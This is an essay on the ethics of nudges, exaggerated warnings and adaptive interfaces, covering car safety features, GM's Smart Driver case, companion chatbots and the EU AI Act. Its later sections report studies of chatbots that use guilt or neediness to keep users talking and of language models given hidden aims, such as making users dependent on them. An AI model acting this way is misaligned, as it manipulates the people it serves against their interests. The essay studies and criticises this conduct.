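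This is not deception as long as the manufacturer raises the reading only as much as the inaccuracy of its instruments requires. The rule is public, and nobody is trying to give the driver a false belief. But a manufacturer that could measure speed to within 1 km/h and still added 8 km/h to slow people down would be deceiving its customers while obeying the law.

It would also gain little, because many drivers have a phone or navigation system that shows a more accurate speed. A driver who notices that her car reads 8 km/h high will allow for it, keeping the needle at 88 in an 80 km/h zone, so the extra margin won't slow her down. If she does the same out of habit in a borrowed car with an accurate speedometer, she will break the limit while believing she is obeying it.

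### What a false alarm costs

People discount warnings in the same way, and the consequences can be worse. Even a small loss of belief in an exaggerated warning can cancel the benefit of exaggerating it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 users each come across ten suspect sites and one dangerous site in a year. A suspect site steals a password from one visitor in 1,000, and a dangerous one from one visitor in ten. Without warnings, the users would lose 10 passwords at the suspect sites and 100 at the dangerous ones.

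| Warnings | Turn back at suspect sites | Turn back at dangerous sites | Passwords saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: mild for suspect sites, strong for dangerous ones | 50% | 90% | 5 + 90 = 95 |
| Strong for both, while users still believe it | 90% | 90% | 9 + 90 = 99 |
| Strong for both, once users have learned to discount it | 70% | 70% | 7 + 70 = 77 |

Compared with honest warnings, exaggeration saves four more passwords at first and 18 fewer later. It becomes a net loss once the share of users who turn back falls from 90% to 86%. The same imbalance will appear wherever a few serious dangers cause most of the harm, because exaggerating the minor dangers can prevent only the small amount of harm that honest warnings about them miss, while it also makes people doubt warnings about the serious ones.

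Inflated warnings can reduce trust even if most users never learn that they are inflated. People who turn back at a warning don't find out that the site was harmless, but people who click through do. These are the users the browser's maker most needs to convince, and they will take the next warning less seriously. They also talk to other people, and security researchers and journalists test such claims. This loss of trust adds to the original objection to lying, which would hold without it.

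Lost trust is also hard to win back. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which robots make mistakes. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at repairing trust as violations accumulate. In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of these strategies returned trust to its earlier level, although the violations may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. Hospital monitors that sound several times an hour also leave little time for trust to recover.

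Denying responsibility can help a robot keep people's trust after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated that when a delivery robot failed, people with high trust in it kept that trust with a probability of 0.88 after a denial, 0.83 after a short explanation and 0.74 after a long one. The paper still advises against denial when the robot is at fault. People have good reason to trust a robot less after it fails, so the long explanation may have given them the most accurate view of it. The long explanation was also the most likely to win back people whose trust was already low.

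### A false signal at a junction

Trust matters because people meet the same devices repeatedly, but in a single encounter a lie can look better. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) models a human driver turning left across the path of a self-driving car, where both cars may hesitate and then both go. The self-driving car has an external human-machine interface (EHMI), a display that shows other drivers what it is about to do. It might deceive the human driver by signalling that it will go first and then giving way. Successful deception made the encounter safer in 40 of 484 modelled cases (8.3%), and an experiment in a virtual-reality simulator supported the model.

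A lie like this works only because other drivers expect the display to be true. If self-driving cars lied in 8% of encounters, drivers would have a reason to hesitate at every display, even honest ones. Liu and colleagues found that the display made the encounter less efficient when participants had little trust in it. The driver turning left is also a stranger to the carmaker and has not agreed to be deceived, whereas a rehabilitation patient could agree in advance to a robot that sometimes under-reports her effort.

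### Nudges that "work best in the dark"

A carmaker that never lies still has to decide how much to explain about how its interface influences drivers. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, warned that the techniques behind nudges "work best in the dark". For example, people buying a car add an expensive radio that they would never buy at that price a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, either by skipping the radio or by deciding that it is worth the money on either day. Bovens infers that if a cafeteria tells students why the healthy food comes first, fewer of them may take it.

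He also asked why Thaler and Sunstein accept cafeteria nudges but reject subliminal messages, even ones the government has announced. He answered by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. An organisation is transparent about the type of influence if it says which techniques it uses. It is transparent about each token, or individual use, if people can recognise that use when it happens. A government could announce that it uses subliminal images, but voters who approved the policy would be "signing a blank check" because viewers could never spot a particular image.

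Complete transparency about each use of the nudge would require something like a notice beside the food, explaining how it is ordered and why. Bovens thinks this would make the nudge less effective. He thinks it is enough if a watchful person could work out the intention behind the arrangement and raise the alarm if the government overstepped its mandate. This protects the minority who never wanted to be nudged, because any of them can choose to be watchful.

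The belt chime easily passes Bovens's test. The calming cabin fails it at first, because even a watchful driver would not connect the light with her own face. But if the maker discloses this type of influence once, she can recognise each use when the light softens as she frowns. No announcement can make a subliminal image recognisable in this way. The inflated warning fails however carefully the user looks, because only the browser's maker has the figures that would expose the exaggeration.

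De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that how easily people can resist an influence depends only weakly, if at all, on whether they can detect it. This challenges a common argument for transparency, that undetected influences are hard to resist. For example, someone who dislikes salad walks past it wherever the cafeteria puts it, without thinking about the layout. If this is right, the main reason for disclosure is that people can only object to an influence they know about, even one they resist without effort.

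### Disclosure in two seconds

Bovens's watchful person has time to look around a cafeteria, but a driver may have two seconds. The notice Bovens imagines beside the food is about 60 words long and takes about 15 seconds to read. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time, so a carmaker has to give most of its explanation before or after it influences the driver.

| Form of disclosure | What it can tell the driver | Main weakness |
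|---|---|---|
| Notice at setup | What the feature is for, how it works and how to refuse it | She forgets it, and other drivers of the car never see it |
| Visible signal | That the car is trying to influence her now | It cannot explain why, and it takes some of her attention |
| Explanation afterwards | What the car did on this trip and what prompted it | It comes too late for her to refuse |

Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023) provide some evidence that disclosing a nudge has little effect on people who decide quickly. In their online experiment, 623 people chose how to split €10 between themselves and an environmental charity. Some saw a form preset to donate all of it, with or without a sentence saying that the researchers had chosen this setting to maximise donations. Among the slower half of participants, the sentence raised the share who kept the preset amount from 13% to 30%. Among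 the faster half, the share barely changed, from 25% to 27%. People took about half a minute on average, so even most of the faster half probably had far more time than a driver has. The researchers did not assign anyone to decide quickly, and the fast participants may have skipped the sentence, but a driver in traffic would have to skip it too.

A visible signal works well if someone has already explained it. Pilots understand the stick shaker at once because they learned what it means in training. In the calming cabin, a small icon could appear whenever the light responds to the driver's face, but drivers would understand it only if they had already heard of the feature.

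Explaining only afterwards has its own risks. *Transparency and nudging*, the review of experiments on disclosure, reports that in some studies people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about it later. It found no such damage in studies that told people in advance. Delay can also matter when a machine has made a mistake. In a simulated evacuation described in *When Robots Say No*, fewer people followed a robot out of the building if it tried to repair their trust after its error than if it did so during the error. A report at the end of the trip is therefore useful in addition to a notice at setup, but is a poor substitute for one.

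A maker does not have to disclose every detail of how an interface influences people. An alcohol interlock would be easy to cheat if it announced the times of its later tests in advance, and the driver can still recognise each test when it comes.

### What happens when people know

Researchers have since tested Bovens's conjecture that nudges work best in the dark. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors what treatment a person wants if she is near death and too ill to say. The article reports the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.

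The form covered five treatments, including a feeding tube and a ventilator. The researchers randomly gave people a form with answers already ticked in favour of either comfort or prolonging life. They told some participants about this beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how many chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

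| When people chose | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had told them | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Again on a blank form, after learning that the first had ticks | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about defaults "with little diminution" in their effect. This is a generous reading. After the warning, the gap between people given opposite defaults was about two-fifths smaller, and the effect was still statistically significant for only one of the five treatments, dialysis. But the warning was unusually discouraging, because it made clear that the ticks were part of an experiment and that other people had received the opposite ones. If a hospital said that its doctors had chosen the default for a reason, patients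 might follow it more readily.

The default ticks had no effect on how people answered a broader question about their overall goal. More than 75% preferred relief from suffering to a longer life, whichever form they were given. Defaults seem to have little influence on people who have already made up their minds, whether or not they are warned about the default.

Later experiments mostly find that disclosure makes no difference or helps slightly. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Two corrections for publication bias removed this advantage, though a third made it larger. It also disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. The University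 of Pennsylvania's Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics describes a similar review of 87 tests, in which disclosure helped in 38% and made no difference in 60%. Disclosure clearly made nudges more effective only when it explained how they work.

These results are reassuring about defaults on forms, which account for 103 of the 117 results that Bruns and colleagues pooled. They are much weaker evidence about lights, voices or alarms, and only two came from outside a laboratory or an online survey. *Transparency and nudging* adds that, in several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple questions about a disclosure they had just seen. People are unlikely to resist a notice they have not understood. Most of the choices also had little at stake for participants. Even so, in one experiment the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell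 from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the default.

A nudge that works equally well after disclosure is not necessarily good for the people being nudged. If someone learns that researchers ticked a box at random and leaves it ticked anyway, the influence is no longer hidden, but the tick may affect her choice as much as before. Disclosure gives her the chance to object, but whether she has regained control depends on whether she uses what she knows when she decides.

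### Asking permission

Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, went beyond disclosure and asked 1,518 UK citizens whether they agreed to be nudged, after explaining what a nudge is with examples such as automatic registration as an organ donor. Although 437 people (29%) refused, the researchers nudged everyone. They invited participants to give some of their extra survey winnings, up to £10, to a charity of their choice, and marked £2 as the default. Then they told participants what they had done.

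Those who had refused gave £4.10 on average and those who had agreed gave £4.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. About two thirds of each group kept the default. But on scales from 0 to 10, the refusers reported 1.3 points more resentment of the nudge and about 1.6 points less happiness, which an organisation that looked only at donations would have missed.

The title claims slightly more than the experiment can show. People chose whether to refuse, and refusers tended to be less trusting, so they might have been less happy with the survey anyway. The difference remained when the researchers matched refusers with similar people who had agreed, but matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. The researchers also had no comparison group of refusers whose refusal they respected, so the unhappiness may have come from learning that someone had asked for their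 answer and ignored it, rather than from the nudge itself.

If so, designers should be careful about offering a choice they will not respect. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot that made a promise after its first failure and then failed again lost more trust than one that did not respond to the first failure. A switch that turns off the calming light is a kind of promise. If a software update quietly turns the light back on, the driver has more reason to resent it than if the maker had never offered the switch.

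Some influences may depend on secrecy. Schütze and colleagues quote Hausman and Welch's demand that governments inform people about such influences "even if doing so undercuts their effectiveness". A carmaker can usually meet this demand with little loss of safety, because it has open alternatives. If drivers stop responding to the cabin light once they know about it, an audible alert for following too closely will still work. The Benrath bus stop is one of the few plausible exceptions, because it would lose its effect if the staff explained it to the patients. The staff can still explain it to the patients' families.

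## What changes when the interface adapts to each person?

A carmaker can easily explain a calming cabin light at setup if the light always works the same way. But over several months, the car's software might detect that the light does nothing for one driver, that a gentle voice calms her, and that she takes advice better on the way home than on the way to work. If the software adapts to this, the notice she read when she bought the car will no longer describe what the car does. The maker might not know what the car does either, because the software chose the voice and the time of day.

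An adaptive nudge changes with data about the individual user. Many writers call it a hypernudge, a term the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017).

### Observe, predict, adjust, measure

An adaptive nudging system observes the user, predicts how she will respond to different prompts, adjusts the prompt, and uses her response to improve its next prediction. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a software design of this kind. The system records the time and place, along with the user's clicks, hesitations and facial expressions. From these signals, a large language model (LLM) estimates how ready she is to change a habit, how much attention she can spare, and whether she is thinking quickly or deliberately. Other components choose a strategy, write the message, and simplify the screen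 if she is distracted.

A belt reminder could work the same way. The car might detect that a driver leaves his belt off on short trips and predict that he will ignore a chime but respond to a voice that mentions his daughter. It plays the voice, records whether he buckles up within ten seconds, and starts the next trip with a slightly better estimate of what persuades him.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and does not change in response to drivers. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver and, if she ignores it, works out a new one from wherever she is. Such a system uses a driver's data to refine the choices she sees, and uses trends across all users to change what everyone sees. The data also go back to the designer, who can store them and use them for other purposes.

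A device can adjust itself without keeping a record of the user. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes customisation, which the user starts, from adaptation to the surroundings and personalisation to an individual. A driver who turns the chime down is customising it. A car that raises the volume when the windows are open is adapting to noise, and needs no information about the driver. A car that learns which sound he obeys is personalising the chime, which requires a record of his behaviour.

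### Why it can be harder to notice and resist

Anyone can photograph a fixed road sign, complain about it, or ask the council what it is for. If every driver gets a different prompt, nobody sees what the others got. Bovens's watchful person might also need to know what the car would have done with someone else to work out the intention behind an adaptive nudge. A mother whose car mentions her children when she speeds may think every driver gets the same message. Yeung adds that the algorithms are complex and that companies usually protect them as trade secrets.

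People also resist fixed prompts by getting used to them, which is dangerous with hospital alarms but useful with advertising. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of research on phone notifications, reports that clicks on messages written from a template typically fall by 15% to 25% over 30 days. On one platform, messages written by a language model kept engagement 18% higher than templates after four weeks. An online shop's system chose between urgency, value, novelty and social proof (the hint that other people are buying) according to what had worked on similar customers. Clicks rose by 12.5%, mostly among people who had not responded to generic messages. These figures come from different systems with different baselines, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that software can overcome the indifference people develop to repeated prompts.

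A carmaker could use the same variety to keep drivers noticing a useful reminder. But Agrawal thinks fixed templates are better for messages such as fraud warnings. The stick shaker also has to feel the same every time, because pilots must recognise it at once.

It is less certain that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. Yeung calls the power of hypernudges "extraordinarily strong". But Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, cite an experiment in which tailoring political messages to their readers brought mixed gains over generic messages, which were already persuasive. Google Maps also isn't hard to resist, since a driver who ignores its advice gets another route to the place she chose.

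A seat belt reminder that tries a harsher sound after each refusal also responds to the driver, but by increasing the pressure. Adaptive software can search this way for the sound each driver finds hardest to bear. Rudinow would call pressure aimed at such a weakness manipulative, but here nobody at the company has to decide to look for one. If the software finds that sound, the reminder is too hard to resist to count as a nudge.

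### What the software counts as success

The loop also needs a target, and compliance is the easiest one to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest belt reminder gets 60% of unbelted drivers to buckle up and an exaggerated one gets 63%. If the maker has 100,000 connected cars that each make two trips a day, and one trip in ten sets off the reminder, the cars can play each message 10,000 times a day. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The three-point gap is more than four times that, so the software could settle on the exaggerated message after one day.

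Crash data accumulate far more slowly than compliance data, so the software will improve compliance long before anyone can tell whether it has improved safety. It automatically does what the browser team did when it shipped the wording that turned back the most users, which is manipulation on Klenk's account.

An engineer could prevent this by giving the software only honest messages to choose from. That is harder if a language model writes the messages. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots were often manipulative even when given seemingly harmless instructions. Santilli and colleagues therefore add a component, separate from the software that writes the nudges, that checks every message against ethical and legal rules before it reaches the user. They showed the design to 13 software architects, who rated it highly. One liked the separation because it makes the check possible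 to test and audit. Another worried that an update to the language model could unintentionally change how the system classifies people.

These opinions show that the design is sensible, but not that the check catches manipulative messages. A component would need the true risk figures as well as the text to catch an exaggerated warning.

### Fewer alarms for people who don't need them

The strongest argument for adaptation is that fixed devices treat very different people alike. Yeung grants that data-driven nudges avoid the bluntness of the speed hump, which slows even drivers who shouldn't be slowed, such as an ambulance driver. A belt chime is similarly blunt when it sounds for a farmer driving in his own field. A car that had learned where and how slowly he drives unbelted could stay silent in the field and chime when he turned onto the road.

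Fitting an alarm to the person can also make it more accurate. Suppose a drowsiness alarm sounds when a driver's eyelids are less than 7 mm apart, because most people's are 10 mm apart when they are awake. A driver whose eyelids are normally 7.5 mm apart will set it off whenever she squints. If the car instead measured her usual opening and sounded the alarm at 70% of it, her threshold would be 5.25 mm and most of the false alarms would stop. The alarm would then intrude on her less, and she would be more likely to believe it when it is right.

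A drowsiness warning that adapts to each driver fails if the car learns the wrong baseline. If a driver buys the car during a month of night shifts, it may treat her tired eyes as normal and give no warning when she is falling asleep. A safe design would let learning reduce false alarms only within limits that the maker has tested on many drivers.

Adaptation can reduce pressure too. A forgetful driver who always buckles up after two seconds needs only a two-second chime. A driver who never responds is a harder case, because the software can be designed either to stop the chime or to try something stronger. If he is alone on an empty road, Mill would want the chime to stop.

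### Smart Driver

General Motors (GM) got into trouble over the third use of data that Yeung describes, storing them for another purpose. From 2016 to 2024 it enrolled millions of American drivers in Smart Driver, a feature that tracked how they drove. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM presented the feature as a way for drivers to improve their safety. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, set out its allegations in *In the Matter of General Motors LLC* (2026).

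Drivers in the programme earned badges, kept up "streaks" of good driving and received comments on their trips. The car recorded when and where they braked hard, accelerated hard or drove faster than 80 mph, and whether they wore a seat belt. GM passed driving records to Verisk and LexisNexis, companies that compile reports for insurers. Many drivers found out only when an insurer refused them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. One told GM's customer service, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company".

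The FTC faulted the way GM enrolled people, usually at the dealership. One screen offered Smart Driver together with alerts about things like low tyre pressure, and a single button accepted both. The next screen's summary listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. GM had told dealers to describe the feature as one of several notifications that help owners look after the vehicle. Anyone who tried to decline the general terms for connected services saw a message that the car would lose automatic crash response and emergency services. GM thus used people's wish to be safe to get them to accept terms that had little to do with safety.

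In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order banning GM for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies such as Verisk and LexisNexis. For 20 years GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions for emergencies. In October GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a case brought by 36 state attorneys general and covering nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. After a separate California settlement in May, GM said it had discontinued Smart Driver in 2024 and strengthened its privacy practices.

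The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office noted that GM reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales. If that figure covers the same drivers as the states' case, it comes to about $2 per driver. A company with millions of customers can be tempted to misuse a safety feature even when it gains very little from each one.

The badges may have been accurate and harmless, but GM concealed their second purpose, which fits Belohrad's view that manipulators project intentions other than their real ones. GM also can't defend the sales as an incentive to drive well. An insurer that openly charges careless drivers more may make them more careful, much as a fine does, but a secret score gives nobody a reason to change. Even an open score could make driving less safe if drivers hesitate to brake because they know hard braking costs them money.

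Consent is a weak safeguard here. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to share their data have not agreed to be deceived, which requires separate consent. Accepting a camera in the cabin does not mean a driver has agreed to let the carmaker change her mood.

### One warning, several motives

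Employers, like insurers, can profit from a safety device. They may want to know which lorry drivers are tired in order to let them rest or to dismiss them. If drivers suspect that drowsiness alerts reach their manager, some will cover the camera or drive in sunglasses, and the device will not protect them.

A record showing that a driver ignored three warnings before a crash helps the maker defend itself in court, whether or not the warnings helped the driver. A maker that wants such records will tend to warn too often, because it benefits from the extra alarms while the driver suffers the alarm fatigue.

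Mixed motives do not make a warning wrong. An insurer that pays for a good drowsiness alarm to reduce its claims still helps its customers. A more useful question is how the device would differ if safety were its only purpose. If nothing would change, the profit is harmless. If the car would sound fewer alarms, keep less data or stop listing the maker's own dealers first, those differences show how the other motive has made the device worse for the driver.

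One way to stop a car's safety system from being used to sell things is to keep its data in the car. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union must warn distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Cameras trigger the warning when a driver looks away for more than three to six seconds, depending on speed. Under a text from the Council of the EU, the system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, in a closed loop, and may not identify the driver. The American magazine Reason, which calls the cameras spying, objects that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these limits.

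A closed loop also limits adaptation. If the system cannot recognise the driver, it has to learn her usual gaze again on every trip, or she has to tell it who she is. This seems an acceptable limitation, since a car can learn a lot in the first ten minutes. If data do leave the car, the maker can ask for consent to each use separately, so that drivers can get flat-tyre warnings without agreeing to a driving score.

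The interface's voice and sounds matter as well as its data. If the voice that warns of ice also recommends a restaurant, drivers will start to hear its warnings as advertising. A carmaker can reserve one voice and one set of sounds for danger warnings and bar other departments from using them.

### Chatbots that care and chatbots that cling

A chatbot adapts to its user even if it stores nothing about her, because each reply depends on what she has just written. Its replies also have a social force that a dashboard light lacks. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions. People respond to a considerate sentence as considerate even when they know software produced it.

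Some chatbots use this to protect users. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. Chatbots may also refer people who mention suicide to a crisis line. A health coach might remind a patient to take her medicine, as one architect in the study by Santilli and colleagues suggested for their design. All three address risks to the user, some of them grave, and a break reminder is as open and easy to ignore as any nudge.

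Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, can apply the same warmth to keep them talking. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The replies often appealed to guilt, hinted at something the user would miss, or sounded needy. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had tried to leave, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

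A coaching chatbot might write "I was worried when I didn't hear from you" to a patient with a heart condition who has missed three doses, and a companion app might send the same message to a lonely man who has spent an evening with his sister. Both messages are false, like the BMW assistant's claim to share a driver's anger, because neither chatbot was worried. But the missed doses give the patient a reason to reply that doesn't depend on the chatbot's supposed feelings. The man has no such reason, and the message makes a good evening feel like neglect of someone else.

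The coach could get the same result honestly by telling her that three missed doses raise her risk and asking whether something is wrong. If the false worry works better, the hospital has to weigh a small wrong against a medical benefit, and it needs evidence of that benefit.

### How far do language models move people?

Shen and colleagues tested chatbots that gave everyday advice, some with hidden aims. Each of the 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, chose a question such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that AI can provide emotional support. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the statement again. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it, some had a hidden prosocial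 aim, such as the user's wellbeing, and some had no hidden aim. Some versions were also given the user's profile.

Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, and a smaller experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same figure. The average counts movement either way, so it does not show how far the chatbots moved people in the intended direction. The median change was close to zero, perhaps partly because the harmful and prosocial versions pushed in opposite directions. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much ratings drift when people just answer twice. It measured beliefs immediately afterwards, not what people later did, and avoided high-stakes subjects.

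Other experiments that Shen and colleagues cite show clearer effects. Sahand Sabour and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots with hidden manipulative aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The aim alone was nearly as effective as the aim combined with explicit psychological tactics, so an auditor who searches a company's instructions for such tactics may find none. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that such models can also persuade people to believe them, apparently through much the same ability.

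Software that detects manipulative language does a poor job of predicting how much a conversation will influence someone. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods, which gave nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the scores were nearly unrelated to how far people's ratings moved, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Even so, the best model was wrong by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for always guessing "no change".

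### Telling the two aims apart

A transcript is therefore weak evidence of an emotional message's effect, and even weaker evidence of its purpose. Data on outcomes are more informative, especially if the company has compared the emotional message with a plain one by showing each to randomly chosen users.

| Feature | Result that suggests it protects users | Result that suggests it keeps them talking |
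|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | People who receive it end long sessions sooner | The company tested several wordings and kept the one that shortened sessions least |
| Crisis referral | More people reach a helpline, a doctor or a relative | People chat for longer, but no more of them reach help |
| Health coach that expresses worry | Patients take more doses, and the worry stops once they do | Patients take no more doses but send more messages |

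A long conversation doesn't prove a bad motive. Someone in a crisis may be safer if the chatbot keeps talking until a person takes over, and a patient may chat with her coach because she likes it. The coach's effects on health and usage need to be considered together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients take 70% of their doses after a plain reminder and 71% after an expression of worry, but spend 4 minutes a day with the plain coach and 19 with the coach that expresses worry. The emotional message would then greatly increase the company's usage figures while doing very little for patients' health, whatever its designers intended.

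The most telling cases are those where the user's interest conflicts with the company's. When someone says goodnight, a companion app could reply with one friendly sentence and let them go, although the company would lose ten minutes of use. Researchers can test from outside the company whether apps do this by saying goodbye to many chatbots, many times, from accounts with different histories. The histories matter because an adaptive system may let new users leave and pressure only the people it has learned will stay.

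## Where does the law draw the line?

A researcher can publish evidence that a companion app pressures lonely users to stay, but it takes a law to make the company stop. The most direct one in the European Union is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation, has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

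The article covers only AI systems. An ordinary seat-belt chime sounds because a latch is open, so the ban does not apply to it, however loud it is. The calming cabin does use AI, since its software infers anger from the driver's face. An exaggerated browser warning would be covered if a language model wrote it for each user, but probably not if a person wrote one text for everybody.

### Technique, behaviour, harm and cause

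The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four further tests, and a practice must meet all of them to be prohibited. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but the Commission wrote them to guide the national authorities that enforce it.

The first condition is that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission calls a technique subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to their decisions. Cabin lighting that softens when a driver frowns could fit that description if he notices the change but doesn't know his frown triggered it. Manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or moments of weakness. One of the Commission's examples is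 background sound or images that alter people's mood. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

Unlike many philosophers, the Commission does not require manipulation to be hidden or intended. It includes influences that people notice but cannot resist, and it does not require intent because software can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives. A seat-belt reminder might therefore count as manipulative if its software found the sound that a particular driver cannot bear. If the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the company can defend itself by showing that it took suitable precautions against serious harm.

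The technique must also distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. A minor influence is not enough, so a light that calms drivers only slightly may not meet this condition. Authorities usually ask how an average member of the target group would respond. When a system tailors its messages, as adaptive nudges do, they may ask about the particular person instead. The voice that mentions a driver's daughter might sway that driver but not the average one.

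The distorted behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user or someone else. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends partly on its severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether they can recover. Bruises and passing discomfort normally do not qualify. The Commission does not list the loss of control over one's own decision as a harm in itself.

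Finally, there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Suppose an AI-written dashboard message exaggerates the danger of ice. If a driver believes it, brakes hard on a clear motorway and causes a pile-up, both links are present. If she crashes because she was reading it, the message caused the crash without distorting a decision, so the ban probably does not apply. Ullman and Chrysler's explanation of the Texas crashes, that drivers were still working out what the sign meant, describes this second kind of harm.

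### Lawful persuasion

The article does not prohibit "lawful persuasion". The European Commission says persuasion may appeal to "reason and emotions", but it is open about its aims and methods, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Manipulation mostly works covertly and often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense. A designer may therefore appeal to a driver's emotions. For example, a car that truthfully says "your daughter is in the back" is unlikely to breach the article if the driver knows the purpose of the message.

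Consent can make a difference even when a technique is subliminal. The Commission gives the example of a program that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, which it does not count as manipulation if the program is transparent and the learner freely chooses it. Bovens complained that voters who approve a government's subliminal messages give it open-ended permission. The language learner agrees for herself, to one program with one purpose, which makes her more like the driver who tells her car not to start after midnight.

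The guidelines also state that an AI system that lawfully warns drowsy drivers to take a break does not fall under Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation. This is an easy case because the alert is open, true and in the driver's interest. But the Commission's marks of persuasion do not always occur together. The calming cabin, for example, may serve the driver's interest and still be covert.

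### Manipulation that makes people safer

In such cases, whether the ban applies depends on the harm condition. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking. Quitting is uncomfortable, but the discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefit, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm and the ban does not apply. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. This must refer to hidden purposes, because the technique itself is hidden.

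By the same reasoning, the ban does not cover the calming cabin, as long as calm drivers crash no more often than angry ones. It also does not cover an AI-written page that exaggerates the danger of a website, unless turning back seriously harms the user, for example by keeping a patient from urgent medical advice. Both could be manipulation in the Commission's sense and still be legal under the Act. The ban applies only to manipulation that does harm, though harm is probably not the only thing wrong with manipulation.

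There are good reasons for the limit. The Commission says authorities should read Article 5 narrowly because violations of it interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Without the harm condition, the article might prohibit a company from sending its own staff fake phishing emails to train them, another of the Commission's examples. Few people would think a soft light justifies fining a carmaker 7% of its turnover. Other laws still apply. European consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and data protection law governs what the camera records.

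The strongest objection is that the calming cabin lacks evidence of a benefit as clear as the chatbot's. Nobody doubts that giving up smoking is good for people, but in the BMW simulator the light made drivers wander more within their lane. Yet the maker does not have to show that its light prevents crashes, while an authority has to show that the light is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Detecting a small rise in crashes takes so much data that a cabin that made driving slightly more dangerous could stay on the market for years before anyone knew.

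The guidelines also treat similar cases differently. Subliminal techniques in the treatment of a mental illness are lawful if, among other things, the patient or a legal representative gives explicit consent. The smoking chatbot uses the same kind of technique for a similar purpose, but the Commission does not mention consent. A smoker treated by an app should have as much say as a patient treated in a clinic.

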